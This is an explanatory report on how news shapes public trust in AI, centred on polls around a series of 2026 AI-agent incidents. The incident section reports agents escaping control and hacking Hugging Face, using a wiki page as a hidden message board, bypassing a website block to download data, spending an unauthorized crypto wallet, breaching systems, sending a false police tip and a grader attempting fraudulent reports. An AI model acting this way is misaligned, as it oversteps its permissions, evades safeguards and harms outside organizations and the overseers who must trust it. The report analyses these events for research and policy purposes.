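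An experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether the effects of reading about AI last more than a few minutes. Researchers hired American online workers to classify eight expert comments by tone. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers completed a survey that appeared to come from a different employer and asked whether algorithms should replace people in various government decisions.

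The comments still affected support for AI. Workers who had read positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read negative comments were eight points less likely to support it than the fashion group. Overall, positive comments had the stronger effect, the opposite of what Slovic's principle would predict. People who were already sceptical became more favourable after reading positive comments, while negative ones hardly affected them. Neither kind had much effect on views about using AI for parole and other decisions that can punish individuals.

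The same experiment compared reading with personal experience. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff decided whether each worker got a better-paid task. Workers whose boss was an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in government didn't change, even among those it had turned down. People may not connect a disappointment at work with public policy. A rejection is also not necessarily an error, so the result is weak evidence of how they would react to seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

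Bad news about AI can also affect trust in the journalists who report it. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) expected warnings about AI-generated disinformation to make people unsure what to believe and send them back to professional journalists, who check their facts. They assigned 658 Dutch participants to read one of five kinds of article about generative AI, from alarmist to reassuring, or an unrelated article.

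Participants who read the negative articles did not become more uncertain, but they trusted journalism less. Dobber and colleagues suggest that such warnings affect how people see the whole information environment and don't help them distinguish journalism from the rest of it. If so, a newspaper that warns readers about AI fakes may lose some of their trust. The warnings may also exaggerate the danger, since disinformation makes up only 1% to 6% of what people in the United States and Europe typically see, according to research that Dobber and colleagues cite.

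None of these three experiments tested news about a specific AI failure. Nikolova and Angrisani's texts described advances, and the workers read general predictions about AI, such as that it could discriminate by race. Dobber and colleagues' negative articles were about AI that works well enough to deceive people. The BBC and Ipsos experiment comes closer, because people learned that a real AI summary contained errors.

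### Trust in AI over several years

Long-running surveys cover the period when many of the best-known AI failures happened. The public relations firm Edelman reported in 2024 that trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Most people had never used a chatbot when that decline began, and the figures measure trust in companies, not in the accuracy of their products.

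The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024. The 2023 increase followed ChatGPT's release and may have had more to do with AI suddenly becoming powerful and widely available than with any publicized failure, but the survey can't separate the two. Ipsos finished the 2024 survey in early May, a few weeks before Google's glue answer spread, so the 50% can't reflect that failure. The share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024.

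CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and analysis, reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% as coverage became more sceptical. If the figures are right, sceptical coverage didn't prevent trust from rising, though trust might have risen further without it. CARMA has a commercial interest in showing that media coverage is worth measuring, but this finding doesn't make coverage look influential. The small size of the rise is a bigger problem. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, a four-point difference would be only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

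These figures all predate the AI agent incidents that made headlines from the summer of 2026. They also describe whole populations, so they can't show whether the people whose trust rose were the ones who read the sceptical coverage. Many of them may have started using AI and found it helpful. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record both what they read and how they use AI to tell these explanations apart.

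## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the polls around them

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that its AI agents had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Over the next three months OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed many more cases of agents doing things nobody had authorized. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI before and after these disclosures, so we can look for an effect on opinion. The comparison should use the dates of the disclosures and the interviews, because many incidents happened months before the public heard of them, and some polls published after the first disclosures used interviews from before them.

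### When the incidents happened and when the public learned of them

OpenAI's first disclosures were irregular, and outsiders sometimes reported incidents before it did. In early September, safety researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI then promised to publish cases systematically. It released the first six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

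By 16 October the list had 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The site blocked its first request, and the agent got around the block, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

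An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Anthropic's most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude had also taken unauthorized actions in one of the institute's tests. On 9 September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)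 added a fourth case from the company's own tests.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. They included submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. In one, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

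| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude enters a real system during a test (fourth case) | January | 9 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI agent downloads hospital data | June | mid-October |
| OpenAI agent spends cryptocurrency | 26 June | mid-October |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | July | July |
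| Claude sends a false tip to the police site | July | October |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | mid-October |

### How common the incidents were

Some of the disclosures included enough information to calculate a failure rate, but the results are wildly different.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. After discovering the fourth, it scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, a rate of one per 120 million. But in the British test, Claude took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

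The British runs were hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks in the 481 million transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything. Neither figure is the failure rate an ordinary customer should expect, and a reader who saw only one of them could be very alarmed or completely reassured.

The cases are better evidence about particular flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Both are good reasons to be careful about giving an agent access to a bank account, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot will get a historical date right.

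### Opinion before and after the disclosures

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) presented Pew Research Center's latest figures on 18 August, about a month after the Hugging Face story broke. It reported that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 50% in Pew's 2025 survey. This small rise can't be a reaction to the disclosures, because Pew interviewed the 3,488 respondents on 22–28 June, before the story broke. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, lists the interview dates of five such surveys.

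The most useful before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which had asked twice before the disclosures whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The earlier answers are in a table of trends from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the new ones are in its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. On 24–28 September AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. Pew asked about pace in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, Pew Research Center, 2026), and YouGov (2026) did so in May.

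| Opinion | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Expected harm | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | Pace | 63% in February 2026 (Pew), 71% in May (YouGov), 64% in September (AP-NORC) |
| AI's information can be trusted most or almost all of the time | Trust in answers | 22% in April 2025, 21% in March 2026 |
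| Some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies | Trust in people | 24% in September 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Fear | 73% in September 2026 |
| Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support for regulation | 86% in September 2026 |

Except on pace, all these figures are Quinnipiac's.

The share of respondents who expected harm from AI rose by 11 points in the year before the disclosures and did not rise after them. If Quinnipiac's September poll was about as large as its March poll of 1,397 people, Quinnipiac could easily have missed an increase of two or three points, but it is unlikely to have missed another increase of 11 points.

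The answers about pace don't suggest a jump in concern either. Excluding the 16% who chose Pew's "not sure" option, 75% of its respondents in February thought AI was moving too quickly. That share and YouGov's 71% were both higher than AP-NORC's 64% in September. Different pollsters get different answers, so this doesn't prove that concern fell. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks after its first, and the share saying "too fast" was lower among Democrats, Republicans and independents, by two to ten points in each group.

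YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, suggests the opposite. YouGov surveys people who sign up to take polls, a method that Roser excluded from his comparison because it can produce badly biased results. But a pollster that uses the same method each time can still detect a change, so this poll is the best sign that opinion shifted in September, though it doesn't identify the cause.

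Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Its announcement compared the answers about daily harm with those from March but gave no earlier figure for survival, so the 73% is not evidence that the incidents increased fear. Some of this fear predates the incidents, since YouGov reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was already rising in 2025. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

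Trust in AI's answers may even have been growing. AP-NORC conducted interviews for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) between 29 July and 10 August, just after the Hugging Face story and during Anthropic's first disclosures. In announcing the results, AP-NORC (2026) reported that confidence in AI-generated information had improved. Daily chatbot use had nearly doubled since 2024, from 6% to 11%, yet 52% of adults expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade.

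### Jobs, data centres, the election and warnings from AI leaders

Even a clear rise in concern that autumn would have had several possible causes. Worry about jobs is the strongest candidate for the earlier rise. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, slightly more than the rise in expected harm. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. In Gallup's, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the year to May 2026. All of these polls were taken before the news about Hugging Face.

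*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions three other influences: data centres had become an issue in major races before the November elections, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and President Trump opposed one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also connects a September poll with warnings from industry figures. The effect of such warnings is especially hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the incidents gave the leaders something to warn about.

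Politics seems to have mattered. In YouGov's poll from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22. The two pollsters' methods may account for part of the change, but the campaign may also have widened the gap by giving voters a reason to follow their own side, since news of a hacked website should worry both parties. By late September, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter rules on AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

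When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This also suggests that the incidents did not dominate people's thinking, although the share more worried about agents could have been much lower before July.

### How researchers could separate the causes

A larger poll would help, but it would not be enough on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change between two separate samples, a pollster would need about 9,800 people in each. Interviewing the same people twice would require only about 2,900 people if their two answers had a correlation of 0.7. The pollster should also ask respondents which stories they had heard, as Morning Consult did after the crash in Tempe.

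Two survey rounds by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provide a suitable baseline. The center surveyed more than 1,300 people in each round, in February–March and June–July, and repeated many of the same questions. The second round ended on 19 July, just before news of the Hugging Face hack spread. Repeating the survey would cover the right period but would not separate the effects of the incidents from those of the election.

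Comparing polls from different places could help separate the effects of the incidents from those of the American elections. The Medicare breach was presumably bigger news in Australia than in New Zealand, and neither country voted in those elections. If trust in OpenAI fell more in Australia than in New Zealand after September, while trust in other technology companies changed equally in both, the breach would be a plausible cause. The false tip allows a similar comparison between Philadelphia and other American cities.

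An experiment could isolate the effect of the news. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a true report about an agent incident, AI and jobs, a new data centre, a warning from an AI executive or an unrelated subject. They would measure trust in a named product, fear, support for regulation and actual use immediately afterwards and again a month later. This would show how each kind of story can affect readers, and the surveys would show how many people had seen such stories outside the experiment.

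### Public concern and METR's review

Whether the public's level of concern is reasonable does not depend on whether the incidents caused it. There is no accident rate for catastrophes that have never happened, so the public's view has to be compared with expert judgement. On 20 October METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developers did not intend.

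METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because their training or the company's safeguards made them safe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

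METR's finding of low risk is compatible with 73% of Americans being concerned about human survival, because METR judged the models of July 2026 and Quinnipiac asked about future systems. If limited ability is the main protection, the danger could grow as models improve, so someone who fully agreed with METR's review could reasonably be very concerned.

Polls about concern also don't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% has good reason to be concerned, as does someone who puts it at 60%. Roser's statement that most Americans "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival is therefore true only in a weak sense. The 27% in Jain's survey who called extinction likely made a much stronger claim. METR's review doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because it covers only one company's current models and not other companies'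 models or future ones.

On regulation, public opinion comes closer to METR's view. If outside experts find a company's own evidence inadequate, there is a good case for independent safety standards, which 86% of people supported. That support can't have come from METR's review, because METR published it three weeks after the poll. Many people have other reasons to distrust the companies. In an earlier CBS News poll, large majorities thought that a desire for power, or to replace human workers, was among the companies' main motives for encouraging people to use AI.

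To test whether public trust is calibrated, researchers would have to ask experts and the public the same question, such as how likely a model now in use is to cause a specific kind of catastrophe within a year. They would also need to ask about each company separately and repeat the question as models changed. The answers would have to be numerical probabilities instead of words like "low", and experts may be unable to agree on a number.

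### What disclosure and delay do to trust

OpenAI's list grew from six cases to 19 in a month, but most of the misbehaviour dated from May or June. A chart of the cases by publication date would therefore give the false impression that misbehaviour surged in the autumn. Even the cluster in early summer might only reflect where OpenAI had looked.

The list is also incomplete. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour connected with its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. OpenAI publishes cases voluntarily and chooses which to include.

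Public incident counts can therefore make a more dangerous company look safer. Suppose one company's agents cause 100 incidents in a year. It finds 60% of them and publishes them all, so the public hears of 60. A second company's agents cause 300. It finds 10% and publishes half of those, so the public hears of 15, a quarter of the first company's count, even though its agents caused three times as many incidents. If customers and regulators judge by the public count, they punish the first company for looking carefully and being honest about what it found. Algorithmic transference would spread some of the damage to the second company, but that would do little to reward the first.

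The polls all cover AI or its leaders as a whole, so none can show whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost trust by disclosing these cases. Older experiments suggest that it is often better to disclose a problem before others do. In *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that damaging information had less effect on mock jurors when the side it hurt revealed it first.

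Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, found that apologizing restored more trust than denial when people were accused of incompetence, but less when they were accused of dishonesty. If evidence of guilt emerged later, those who had apologized were trusted more than those who had denied the accusation. An AI company that failed to contain an agent looks incompetent, so these results suggest it should admit the failure. If it hid the failure for months, it also looks dishonest, and an apology may restore much less trust. The experiments were about people, not AI companies, so they are only a rough guide.

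It therefore matters whether a company was slow to find an incident or slow to report it. Claude's intrusion in January went unnoticed until August, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, so most of the delay was in detecting it. OpenAI learned of the cryptocurrency payment in September, more than two months after it happened, and disclosed it in October. The people affected may not care which kind of delay it was, because they could not protect themselves in either case. The police in Philadelphia objected to the delay even though the tip had gone straight to spam.

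Nobody seems to have measured how much such delays reduce trust. An experiment could describe the same incident to all participants and vary only three facts: how long the company took to notice it, how long the company then took to tell anyone, and whether the company or a journalist made it public. If people punish late detection as heavily as concealment, a company that finds an old incident has little to gain from disclosing it.

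Common rules would reduce the penalty for disclosing incidents honestly. OpenAI notes that the industry has no shared standard for these disclosures. A useful standard would define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and require companies to publish how many agent runs they searched for incidents. Because a company could keep a clean record by not looking, outside auditors would also need to check a random sample of runs.
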